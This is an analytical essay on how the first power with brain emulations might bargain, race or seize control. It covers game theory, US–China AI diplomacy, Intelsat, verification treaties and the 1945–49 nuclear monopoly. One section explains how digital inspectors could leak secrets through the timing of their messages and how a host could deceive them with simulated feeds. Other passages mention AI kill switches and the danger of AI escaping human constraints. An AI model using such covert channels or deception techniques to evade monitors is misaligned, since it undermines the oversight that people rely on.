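A leader choosing between a share of the world's resources and a war for all of them has to consider how long it would keep the share. Suppose it has a 95% chance of winning a war this year but only a 50% chance next year, when its rival will have emulations too. Suppose also that controlling all the resources is worth 1 for this year and 10 for ever, with future years discounted. If the leader's losses from war would be 0.3, attacking now is worth 9.2. The rival can promise the leader nine-tenths of the resources for ever, but once the two are equally strong, it will have a strong incentive to demand half. The leader can therefore count on at most all the resources this year and half of them afterwards, which is worth 5.5. Attacking is better for the leader unless its losses from war would exceed 4.

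These figures are based on the assumption that every share of resources is equally valuable. A leading power with sharply diminishing returns may be content with half, and with logarithmic utility it could refuse even a 90% chance of taking everything. An expiring lead is therefore most dangerous when the power's leaders want resources without limit or fear what the rival will do as an equal.

Shifting power makes Hanson's forecast of short leads less reassuring. He is right that a one-year lead is harmless if a year is too short to prepare a seizure. But if a year is barely enough, the leader would have to decide quickly and rely on untested plans. A leader that expected to stay ahead for twenty years could trade for a while and find out whether its rivals were dangerous. A leader with a short lead might also try to extend it, for example by stopping chip exports. That would weaken its own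 reason to attack but give its rivals more reason to attack.

Powell describes another motive for war, which is to end the yearly cost of deterring an enemy. This motive doesn't require any change in power. If deterrence takes 5% of the pie every year for ever, the total cost is worth 0.5 of a year's pie today, more than the 0.3 cost of a war that is sure to succeed. In a 1953 letter, President Eisenhower worried that the endless expense of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Other Americans had first called for an attack several years earlier. A leader with emulations would have to watch for hidden emulation projects for as long as its rivals stayed independent, although copied inspectors might do this cheaply.

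A ruler may also be losing his hold on office. In another of Powell's models, the faction in power can't bind its domestic opponents to a deal, and victory abroad helps it stay in power. Suppose whoever governs takes 80% of the state's wealth and the opposition gets 20%. If the ruler has a 50% chance of staying in office in peacetime and a 90% chance after winning a war, he gets on average 50% of the state's wealth in peace and 74% after a victory. If a war has a 95% chance of success but destroys a fifth of both sides' combined wealth, he can expect about 56% of the original total by fighting, compared with 50% in peace even if the other side surrendered everything. With a reliable force of emulated police, his chance of staying in office after a victory would probably be well above 90%.

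### Total war as a self-fulfilling prophecy

These calculations depend on what each side expects of the other, and Hanson thought that expectations alone could start a war. In "Total Tech Wars", reprinted by Hanson and Yudkowsky, he wrote that a total war "exists exactly when any substantial group believes it exists". Such a group believes that the enemy will accept only total victory, that surrender is unthinkable, and that whatever one side gains the other loses. Its members refuse to cooperate with the enemy, tolerate little dissent or luxury at home, and put every resource into growth or fighting. When the other side sees this, it has reason to do the same.

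Such a war need not involve any shooting at first. A side may do best to grow quietly and turn its wealth into weapons only at the end. This strategy is hard to distinguish from rapid peaceful growth, so a nervous government could see evidence of total war in almost anything a successful competitor did.

Hanson thought big new technologies were especially likely to make people think in terms of total war, because they make the outcome of any rivalry less predictable, which encourages whoever is behind and alarms whoever is ahead. He added that governments have wasted a great deal of money on technological races they thought they had to win, and that they tend to overestimate the advantage of being first. So he wanted people to avoid discussing total war in ways that others could reasonably take as a sign of their own intentions, and to avoid treating other people's discussion of it as strong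 evidence of what those people intend. But he accepted that if powerful groups really were treating a technology as a total war, others might have to do the same.

Yudkowsky disliked the phrase "total tech war" because he thought it might provoke violence. He preferred "winner-take-all", because one project can gain the option of dominating the world without fighting. Hanson answered that if everything is at stake, it hardly matters whether the winner shoots you or lets you starve.

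Yudkowsky's more important reply was that prophecies are self-fulfilling only on steep ground, the middle of his three landscapes. At a cliff, keeping quiet about the danger would not remove it and would make any remedy harder to arrange.

He then asked Hanson what he would do if a winner-take-all technology really were coming. Hanson said that if he knew he was in a total war, he would fight. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong answer because the obvious question was how to avoid the war. He mentioned binding agreements that the parties could enforce by examining each other's source code or by continuous monitoring. Shulman similarly preferred treaties backed by inspection. Miller suspected that Hanson and Yudkowsky were partly talking about different periods, with Hanson thinking of the years just after the first emulations and Yudkowsky of a later intelligence explosion. If those periods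 are far apart, both men could be right.

### Two games

Miller said that killing everyone would make sense if attack became much easier than defence. That situation is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual peace to mutual war. This table lists the leader's payoff first and the rival's second.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival attacks |
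|---|---|---|
| **Leader holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Leader attacks** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival holds back, the leader gets 5 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If the rival attacks, the leader gets 1 by attacking and nothing by holding back. The same is true for the rival, so both attack and each gets 1.

Fearon compares this to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. In many such dilemmas, people learn to cooperate because they meet again and can punish a betrayal. That doesn't work here because the betrayed gunslinger would be dead, and a seizure of control would likewise leave its victims unable to punish it.

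An advantage to striking first can have this effect even when war is destructive. Suppose whoever attacks first has a 70% chance of winning everything, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the total by fighting. Each side could then expect 60% from attacking first, so each would need at least that much to hold back, and they can't both have it. If each would lose 25% by fighting, each would need only 45%, and they could agree on a split. Fearon doubted that such an advantage had often been large enough to cause a war by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders had extreme ideas about the value of attacking first, he found no sign that they thought one side would want to attack whatever settlement they reached. He thought the advantage more often makes other causes of war worse by leaving fewer deals that both sides would accept.

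Hanson's worry fits a different game, the assurance game, in which each side prefers peace as long as it expects the other to keep it.

| Assurance game | Rival holds back | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **Leader attacks** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here the leader should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the rival will too. Mutual peace and mutual war are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do. A speech that lowered each side's confidence in the other's restraint from 40% to 30% would be enough to start a war that neither wanted.

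Fearon thought it far-fetched that two states would fight for this reason alone, since they could simply talk. But talking may not reassure the rival. In this table, a leader that has already decided to attack gets 3 if the rival holds back and only 1 if it doesn't, so it would promise peace anyway. The rival needs to see the leader do something that a leader planning an attack would be unwilling to do, such as opening its server farms to foreigners.

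Inspection can also turn the first game into the second. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma, inspectors have a 60% chance of noticing preparations for an attack in time for the other side to respond, which would lead to mutual war instead of a successful surprise. Attacking a peaceful rival is then worth 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6, less than the 3 from holding back. With these payoffs, any chance of detection above 50% is enough. Shulman's treaties would therefore not need perfect inspectors, but each side would have to be able to respond to what the inspectors found. On a real cliff, a rival might learn that the leader was about to take over but be unable to stop it.

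### Racing to be first

Fear of coming second could make the race to develop digital minds dangerous in itself. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models such a race for AI, not emulations. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's level of safety is also the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, a team is as happy for another team to succeed safely as to do so itself. At 1, it regards another team's success as no better than a disaster.

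If two teams know each other's skill, the better one can maintain a level of safety equal to its lead in skill divided by the enmity between them, up to a maximum of 1. If it were more careful than that, the other team would take fewer precautions in order to overtake it. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the winner's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. The chance of disaster falls to 50% if enmity is 0.4, and to zero if enmity is 0.2 or lower. Extra teams can also make the race more dangerous.

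Information can also raise the risk of disaster, though this is less obvious. Suppose enmity is 1 and each of two teams is equally likely to have any level of skill between 0 and 1. If neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own, the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know their own and each other's skill, it rises to 67% on average, because close competitors know that a small cut in safety could decide the race.

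This is a problem for treaties that only let each side see the other's progress. Such openness could prevent a war started by a false alarm but still push two close competitors to take more risks, so the treaty would also have to limit what they did. For emulations, those risks would include skipping checks on whether the copies were sane and loyal. However, the model leaves out war, including the possibility that the second-place team attacks the winner.

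In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's theory to a conflict between people and AI systems that have their own goals and roughly human-level power. He expects deals to fail for three main reasons. First, nobody can measure AI capabilities well, so the two sides may disagree about who would win. Second, those capabilities may jump suddenly, which makes promises unreliable, as Powell described. Third, the two sides may lack focal points, the obvious limits that human enemies often respect without negotiating, such as a border or a rule against attacking cities. An AI system may have no cities, civilians or territory. Goldstein suggests monitoring AI capabilities more closely, capping their growth, and perhaps giving AI systems territory or a vote.

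A war with a leader's emulations might share the last problem, although emulations would have human minds. A server farm could house a million civilians and also serve as a barracks, so the two sides would struggle to agree on what to spare. The second problem would be at least as bad if emulations improved their own software. However, Goldstein says the bargaining model does not apply when one side is vastly stronger, because the stronger side would then lose almost nothing by fighting. A leader that far ahead would have no reason to negotiate under that model.

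### How Washington and Beijing describe the race

Official statements about AI in 2025 and 2026 suggest how governments talk when they believe a decisive technology may be close, though a race for emulations might look different from one for AI systems. At a Pacific summit in November 2025, President Xi Jinping called for a world organisation to govern AI and make it a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. The United States had rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies, and its position did not change when the new organisation started work in Shanghai in 2026.

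In September 2026, a day after Anthropic's chief executive said the industry should slow down, President Trump told reporters he wanted to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins". ChinaTechNews' *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026) reports that he blamed "negative forces" for warnings about the technology. Two days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said no country or company could solve the problem alone, according to Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026).

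Xi visited Washington later that month. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he put the American lead at a year or more and said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Yudkowsky would expect a leader to reason this way on steep ground. Trump's estimate may be wrong, since China's best open model was only about three months behind the best public American one in early December. But American laboratories keep stronger models to themselves, so the true lead could be longer, and Beijing can't easily tell by how much.

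The strongest Chinese warning came on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. 青原 (2026) wrote in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance") that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. The essay also criticises unnamed "individual countries" for treating AI as a security matter and a tool of rivalry, restricting exports and forming exclusive clubs. It says that trust between the great powers keeps declining as a result, and that they struggle to cooperate on controlling military AI. It recommends that they start with less sensitive matters, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, and build trust from there.

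Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports his judgement but notes that the essay does not call for a slowdown and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view. Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) repeated the warning on the journal's website on 27 November. Meanwhile, Chinese companies are pursuing the self-improvement that the essay warns about. The developer Zhipu, for example, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

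Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) reports. The next day he said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", and his treasury secretary said they wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions.

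Each position suits the country that holds it, because a leader can gain by keeping its discoveries to itself and a follower gains if everybody shares. China's calls for cooperation are therefore weak evidence of what it would do if it were ahead. Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology and Beijing threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. But in September the two governments had extended their trade truce and discussed lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods. Governments that believed they were in Hanson's total war would not be extending a truce or discussing lower tariffs.

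## Alliances, treaties and shared control

The United States and China still trade partly because each needs things the other sells. A leader with emulations would also need foreign suppliers at first, and those suppliers could ask for a share of control in return for their goods. They would have to secure it before the leader's copied workers learned to make those goods themselves.

### What others can withhold

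Emulations need computers, and the United States can't make the best ones alone. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), nobody can currently replace the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC or the Dutch company ASML, which makes machines for printing chips. An emulation project would depend on both companies, and probably on a few makers of brain scanners.

Most of the countries in this position are middle powers, such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, which are rich but can't match a superpower. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* forecasts that five American companies will spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI, and concludes that no coalition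 of middle powers could spend as much. Middle powers therefore have more influence as suppliers than as competitors. Chatham House advises them to become indispensable in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands has through ASML.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) lists threats that allies could make against an American project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. They could sell chipmaking machines to China instead, forbid their citizens from working on the project, or close their markets to its products. They could also demand guaranteed access to the best models in exchange for land and electricity for data centres. Anton Leicht, who studies AI policy, told 80,000 Hours that he did not yet know of any deal that included such a guarantee,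 but he expected later deals to include one.

The value of legitimacy is harder to measure, but a leading power has given up sole control for it before. In the early 1960s the United States had the money and technology to build a global satellite network by itself. It chose to share ownership through an international organisation, Intelsat, under no serious pressure from its allies. Forethought explains that Washington wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and imposing an American network on them would have defeated that purpose. The United States also needed foreign ground stations and radio frequencies, which an international body allocated by a vote in which each country had one vote.

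### Leverage that runs out

Suppose chips from one foreign supplier add $1 trillion a year to the leader's income. Replacing them would take ten years, eight for engineering and two for construction. An embargo would cost the leader $10 trillion, so the supplier could demand almost that much. If emulated engineers do the engineering ten times as fast, the embargo would cost $2.8 trillion. If the leader has also stored two years' worth of chips, the cost falls to $0.8 trillion.

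A supplier that agreed today to accept $5 trillion once the emulations were working would probably never receive most of it, because by then the leader would lose only $0.8 trillion by refusing to pay. Because of this commitment problem, the supplier should ask for payment in advance, or for an asset it can keep control of, such as server farms on its own soil.

*Tom Davidson's Shortform* suggests that middle powers exchange chips for continued use of America's best AI. In the longer version that Forethought published, Davidson hopes they can stay rich because AI will still need their factories, labour and local knowledge. But emulations that ran robots would eventually supply the labour and much of the knowledge. He warns that middle powers will have less leverage the longer they wait, and says their only real alternative to America is to sell to China. Threatening to do so might get them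 better terms, but actually doing it could put them under China's control instead of America's.

Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, shows what countries can get in return for their consent, and why timing mattered. The European governments considered threatening to build a rival network, realised that they lacked the technology, and settled for the best terms available. Under the interim agreement of 1964, the United States had 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. Important decisions needed a further 12.5%, so some Europeans had to agree. For certain decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that share, so the United States could then proceed with their support and no European votes.

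In return for these favourable terms, the United States promised to renegotiate. The final agreement took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40%. Everybody had expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans could wait for a better deal. Countries bargaining with a leader whose lead is growing should want the strongest guarantees at the start. Forethought notes that a leader that expected its dominance to grow would also be less willing to trade away later influence.

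An even earlier deal might be easier to reach. *Superintelligence 28* summarises Bostrom's argument that countries should start collaborating while none of them knows who will benefit most. But few governments will put much effort into a technology they don't yet consider important.

### Why a strong state might tie its own hands

The political scientist John Ikenberry offers a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on the leading state's generosity. In an essay on his book *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2019) describes how newly powerful states tried to shape a new order in 1815, 1919, 1945 and at the end of the Cold War. Such a state can dominate the others, withdraw, or build an order that they accept. Weaker states will resist that order if they fear that the powerful state will later dominate or abandon them. To reassure them, the powerful state joins institutions that make both harder,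 such as alliances with shared commands and trade bodies with common rules.

Ikenberry calls this strategic restraint. The strong state gives up some of what it could take now. In return, other states cooperate without constant threats, and rules written at its peak may go on favouring it after those states have caught up. Roland (2003), reviewing the book, quotes its description of stable political orders as having "low returns to power and high returns to institutions". In such an order, a country gains little extra by becoming the strongest, so losing that position is less frightening.

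Some evidence supports the theory. Ikenberry, in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, used it to explain why America's alliances survived the collapse of the Soviet Union, when many scholars had expected them to weaken. But Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, doubted that bodies such as NATO limit a dominant state. Ikenberry later described the first Trump administration's policy as a "radical assault" on the order America had built. If the United States could attack the institutions meant to bind it, they did not bind it very tightly, though they had by then lasted about seventy years.

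Emulations would weaken both of Ikenberry's main reasons for a leading power to restrain itself. Copied police could make coercion cheap, and a permanent lead would leave no decline to insure against. Suppose a leader can either join institutions and receive 50 a year for thirty years, or 1,500 in all, or dominate the others and extract 90 a year at its peak, minus the cost of policing them. After its peak, the others take revenge and the leader gets only 30 a year. The table gives the leader's total from domination.

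| Yearly cost of policing | Peak lasts 10 years | Peak lasts all 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 1,480 | 2,640 |

Institutions are clearly better when policing takes many resources and the peak is short. They lose nearly all of that advantage when policing takes few resources, and dominating is better when the peak is permanent. If policing takes many resources, a leader unsure how long its peak will last should dominate only if it thinks the peak is more likely than not to be permanent. If policing takes few, a chance above about 2% is enough. Diminishing returns would raise both thresholds, because a secure 50 a year would then be worth more than half as much as 100.

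Part of the theory still holds. Until the leading power has a police force of copied digital minds, it needs other people's consent. It may also doubt who will command that force later. A president who trusts herself with an army of copies may not trust her successor, and institutions that give foreigners a veto would bind that successor too. This reason for accepting a veto grows stronger as coercion gets easier, but it doesn't apply to a ruler who expects to stay in office forever, perhaps as an emulation.

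### When inspectors see too little or too much

Institutions can't restrain a leading power that breaks the rules unnoticed. Inspectors have to learn enough to detect cheating, but a state won't admit them if they can also learn how to attack it. How hard it is to meet both conditions depends on whether outsiders can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, and on how much else they would see while checking.

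Battleships' guns and armour distinguished them from merchant ships, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors. Long-range missiles were at first harder to distinguish from space rockets. In 1964 the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for both, so the United States demanded inspections as part of a proposed freeze, and the Soviets refused. By the 1970s missiles sat in silos while space rockets stood on well-known launch pads, so the two sides could limit missiles without visiting each other's bases.

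Nuclear plants are hard to judge from outside, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But they are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so states could accept inspections without revealing much about anything else. By contrast, three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. These weapons were also hard to identify, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. And because satellites served so many purposes by the 1980s, inspections would have exposed some of the most sensitive American secrets.

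Treaty limits on emulations would be hard to verify, as they are for satellites. Outsiders can't see what a server farm is running, and its owner could replace a million emulated accountants with emulated soldiers by loading different files. Inspectors who went inside might see the army's plans and many of the country's trade secrets. AI systems present the same difficulty.

A treaty could forbid acts such as invasion, which everyone can see, without restricting the technology. But states could enforce the ban only after someone had broken it, which is too late if a seizure of control has succeeded.

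Another approach is to count hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)*, a draft AI treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would limit how much computation developers could use to train a model. Governments would track chips and check how their owners used them. Governments can count chips more easily than they can judge intentions, but a limit on hardware would only partly restrain an emulation project. In the earlier worked example of Shulman's growth model, a year of research made emulations 51 times as efficient on the same machines. The draft treaty would also ban dangerous research, but inspectors would find research much harder to observe than chips.

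### Inspectors who forget

In his 2010 paper, Shulman proposed inspectors who could see everything and take nothing home. He imagined two distrustful states, each run by its own superorganism of copies. Their treaty to restrict dangerous technology would work as follows:

1. Each state contributes copies of its own people to joint inspection teams.
2. The teams run inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering. Both states can read its code and examine everything the inspectors see and hear.
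3. The teams enter both territories, where they observe and test everyone for violations.
4. Each inspector has an independent way to alert the outside world, so colleagues from the other state can't silence it.
5. All messages are public, and short enough to leave little room for hidden codes.
6. The inspectors regularly return to an earlier saved state and forget what they have seen.

Shulman's digital inspector could report a violation at a missile base and then lose its memory of everything else, whereas a human inspector would remember where the missiles are. If this worked, states could open even their most sensitive sites, and the dilemma that ended the satellite talks would largely disappear.

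A digital inspector could reveal a missile's position through the timing of a few routine messages. Thirty-six yes-or-no answers are enough to identify any hundred-metre square on Earth. If the inspector can choose the second at which it sends "no violation", within a window of about seventeen minutes, each message can convey ten such answers, so four messages would be enough. Restoring the inspector from a saved copy wouldn't prevent this, since it could have learned the code before anyone made the copy. The host could fix the time and wording of every routine message in advance, but the inspector would still have to be able to raise an alarm at any moment.

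The host could also deceive the inspectors by connecting them to a simulated server farm where everyone obeys the treaty, because a mind that runs as software knows only what its feeds show it. Open code doesn't rule this out, since the host could falsify the camera feeds or alter the chips without changing the program. To prevent this, the two states could build the inspectors' hardware together and send people to check it. Those people would remember what they saw, but they would need to visit only the machines that run the inspectors.

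Each state would also give its rival a copy of someone it trusts. If the host broke the program's protection, it could question thousands of copies of the inspector until it learned what made one talk or lie. If the inspecting state's soldiers were copies of the same person, what the host learned would apply to the entire army. States could avoid the worst of these risks by scanning inspectors who knew no secrets and had no copies serving as soldiers.

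Forgetting also limits what inspectors can detect. An inspector who starts every morning from the same file can't notice that a warehouse has grown slightly each week. The program could keep a sealed record for later inspectors to read, but it would contain exactly the information a spy would want.

The main limitation of Shulman's scheme is that it assumes two powers with emulations, so it is better at keeping peace between equals than at restraining the first power to develop them. That power's rivals would have no emulations to send as inspectors. Human inspectors would be too slow, because emulations running at a thousand times human speed live through about eleven months during one eight-hour shift. Before its rivals could check on it, the leader would have to give them emulations or lend them the machines to scan and run their own inspectors, and doing so would give up much of its lead.

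If the arrangement did work, it might put a single power in control of the world, which many of its supporters wanted to avoid. Shulman wrote that adding more superorganisms to the arrangement could create a global singleton, which he saw as a way to escape ruinous competition. The joint teams would already watch every citizen of the world. If the members also let them punish violations, the teams would be a world police force controlled by the coalition's governments, which could agree to extend the treaty from dangerous weapons to political dissent. Each member could at least raise the alarm about the others, which is more protection than a conqueror would offer, but people outside the coalition would have no inspectors of their own. Much would also depend on whether a member could leave, since a treaty that counted withdrawal as a violation would be permanent.

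### Who would hold the leader to a deal

Recent proposals for shared control concern AI, but most could also apply to emulations. They differ in who would get the means to restrain the leader.

| Arrangement | Who would bind the leader | With what |
|---|---|---|
| A joint project modelled on Intelsat | Its founding partners | Votes, shared decryption keys and kill switches |
| Companies open to foreign investors | Shareholders, courts and the leader's own elite | Property rights, and data centres that other states could seize |
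| Chips in exchange for access | The leader's suppliers | Embargoes, kill switches and AI that refuses to attack them |
| A halt led by the superpowers | The other superpower and its coalition | Chip tracking, inspections and sanctions |
| A boycott by middle powers | States without a leading project | Trade restrictions and, in extreme cases, force |

Forethought has the most detailed plan for a joint project, though it is a rough draft that its author doesn't plan to develop further. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. All countries that followed the rules would share 10%, and investors could buy the remaining 23%. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone.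 Major decisions, such as what the AI should be loyal to, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23% and only the remaining shares counted in votes, America would have 67.5% of the vote, just over two-thirds. The other founders would then be protected only by the requirement that at least five of them agree.

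Voting rights would not restrain the United States if it could take the technology for itself. The founders would therefore encrypt the finished model and divide it among themselves, so that nobody could unlock it unless two-thirds of them agreed. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. Encryption protects a mind only in storage, because the mind has to be decrypted to run, and whoever controls the machine might copy it then. That danger would be worse for emulations, because a single stolen emulation of a researcher could help to rebuild the project. The United States could also disconnect the kill switches on its own soil, so they would deter it only if the other countries could notice and act before it had finished.

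If any one of nine partner governments could use the switch alone, and each had a 1% chance a year of doing so by mistake or in a quarrel, the project would have about a 9% chance a year of losing its data centres. Requiring several governments to act together would reduce this risk but give a partner that cheated more time before the others stopped it.

Members would promise not to use AI to violate outsiders' sovereignty, but outsiders would get no votes on major decisions unless they bought in. China could join, but not as a founder. Beijing might see this more as a bloc preparing to outgrow everyone else than as shared control. The draft also allows permanent arrangements to wait up to five years after AGI arrives. If capability doubled every three months, the project's capability would by then have grown about a millionfold under temporary rules.

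Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) mentions a faster procedure. Once AI passed certain thresholds, the United States would pause its most advanced work for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties. Intelsat's interim agreement took two years, though it concerned something far less important.

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, prefers to rely on existing institutions. Ordinary companies would develop AGI, and people and governments everywhere, including rivals, could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies. Powerful people in the host country would have money at stake, which would give them a reason to hold the government to its promise. If it broke the promise, other states could seize the companies' data centres on their territory.

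Shares might also make rivals less eager to sabotage a project. Suppose a rival expects to lose 10 if the company succeeds but owns shares that would then be worth 20. It should leave the company alone if it thinks the leader is more likely than not to honour the shares. Bostrom admits that investment on today's terms wouldn't persuade America's rivals to give up their own projects, and that the US government might refuse to sell them the best AI. He intends the model for the period before full superintelligence. Property rights suit that period because courts would still have power over the leader, whereas a government that could disarm the world could also cancel foreigners' shares.

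Davidson wants suppliers to use their leverage to demand both kill switches and a more durable protection, which is that America's superintelligent AI refuse to help crush them. America could still grow richer than everyone else. He thinks it might give up little by agreeing, because ruling other countries isn't an important American goal. But America would be fully bound only if it couldn't retrain the AI, switch it off or replace it, which means permanently handing over military and political power. Davidson calls that "an insane degree of irrevocable hand-off to AI". Verifying that America couldn't take back control would be like predicting who would win a civil war.

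If the leader's army were made up of emulations, the suppliers could help choose the people to be copied and test whether the copies would refuse to invade. The copies' motives would be easier to understand than an AI's. But this arrangement would not bind the leader much more tightly, because the leader could secretly scan someone else, and a few loyal copies might be enough to start a second army.

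The remaining proposals try to prevent anyone from gaining such power. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares its proposed treaty to a military alliance between former enemies who face a common threat. In another post, MIRI argues that such a coalition could act without every country's agreement if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. That is plausible if the United States joins, but much less so if the United States is the leading country that the coalition has to stop.

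Some opponents of superintelligent AI want middle powers to start an agreement against developing it without either superpower. The agreement would take effect once its members had a fifth of the world's output and a fifth of its population. Members would restrict trade with any state that continued development, then isolate that state completely, and in extreme cases claim a right to attack it in self-defence. A state that expected total victory within months might endure the isolation. The United States could also offer individual members better terms for leaving, and the first to accept would probably get the best deal.

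Most of these arrangements would be easiest to set up before anyone had a decisive technology. A leader that already had one would have to give up part of its monopoly in exchange for others' promises. The United States offered to do this in 1946, through the Baruch Plan, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons.

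## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan the next month. It was the only state with the bomb until the Soviet Union, which had been working hard to copy it, tested its own on 29 August 1949. These four years are the closest precedent for the position of the first power with digital minds. The United States did not attack or disarm the Soviet Union, and it even offered to give up its bombs. Hanson could count this in his favour, but only if the United States could have seized control and chose not to.

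### What the bomb could do

The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives these figures:

| Year | Weapons in stock | Total explosive power (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

Some sources still give higher counts. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* lists 6, 11, 32, 110 and 235 for the same years. By either count, the United States had very few bombs until 1948. By the official count, its entire 1949 stockpile had less than a third of the explosive power of one hydrogen bomb it tested in 1954.

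Hardly anyone in the public debate knew how many atomic bombs the United States had. In a 1949 speech, Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that governed atomic energy, asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. He said that only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew the answer (Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010).

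Delivering the bombs was also hard. Until mid-1948 the air force had only about 30 to 35 aircraft that could carry them, all B-29s, which could not reach Soviet targets from American soil. A team of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and in mid-1948 all the teams together could prepare only two a day, so 50 bombs would have taken almost a month. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command later that year and ordered a simulated attack, no aircrew hit its target. Half the simulated bombs missed by nearly two miles or more, too far for a Hiroshima-type bomb to destroy the target.

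The Soviet army had about 175 divisions, 30 to 35 of them in Eastern Europe. The Western powers could muster about ten to meet an attack. American planners thought the Soviets could overrun continental Europe in six months, and some thought it would take only two.

In May 1949 a military committee reported on the likely effects of a US atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities. According to Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, the committee expected the attack to destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry, but thought it might also unite the population and make people more willing to fight. The committee still favoured bombing, because nothing else would do so much damage so quickly. Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, describes the war plan that followed, in which the Western allies would lose most of Europe, hold Britain and North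 Africa, and then fight their way back as they had in 1944 and 1945.

Two readers of Grace's post on Bostrom's book disagreed about whether the United States could have dominated the world. One thought it might have, by attacking in the first year with the few bombs it had and quickly building more. The other replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing capacity to the Germans in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have taken the rest of Europe. The stockpile figures favour the second reader, since the United States had only nine bombs in 1946 and added four the next year.

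### When Moscow would catch up

American intelligence expected the monopoly to last much longer than it did. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the estimates. In October 1946, analysts predicted a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947, they thought a bomb before 1953 doubtful and one before 1951 almost impossible. By July 1948, they considered mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. They repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. British intelligence came closer, forecasting January 1951. The Soviet government had been more optimistic than either, and Holloway writes that the test came twenty months after the target it had set in 1946.

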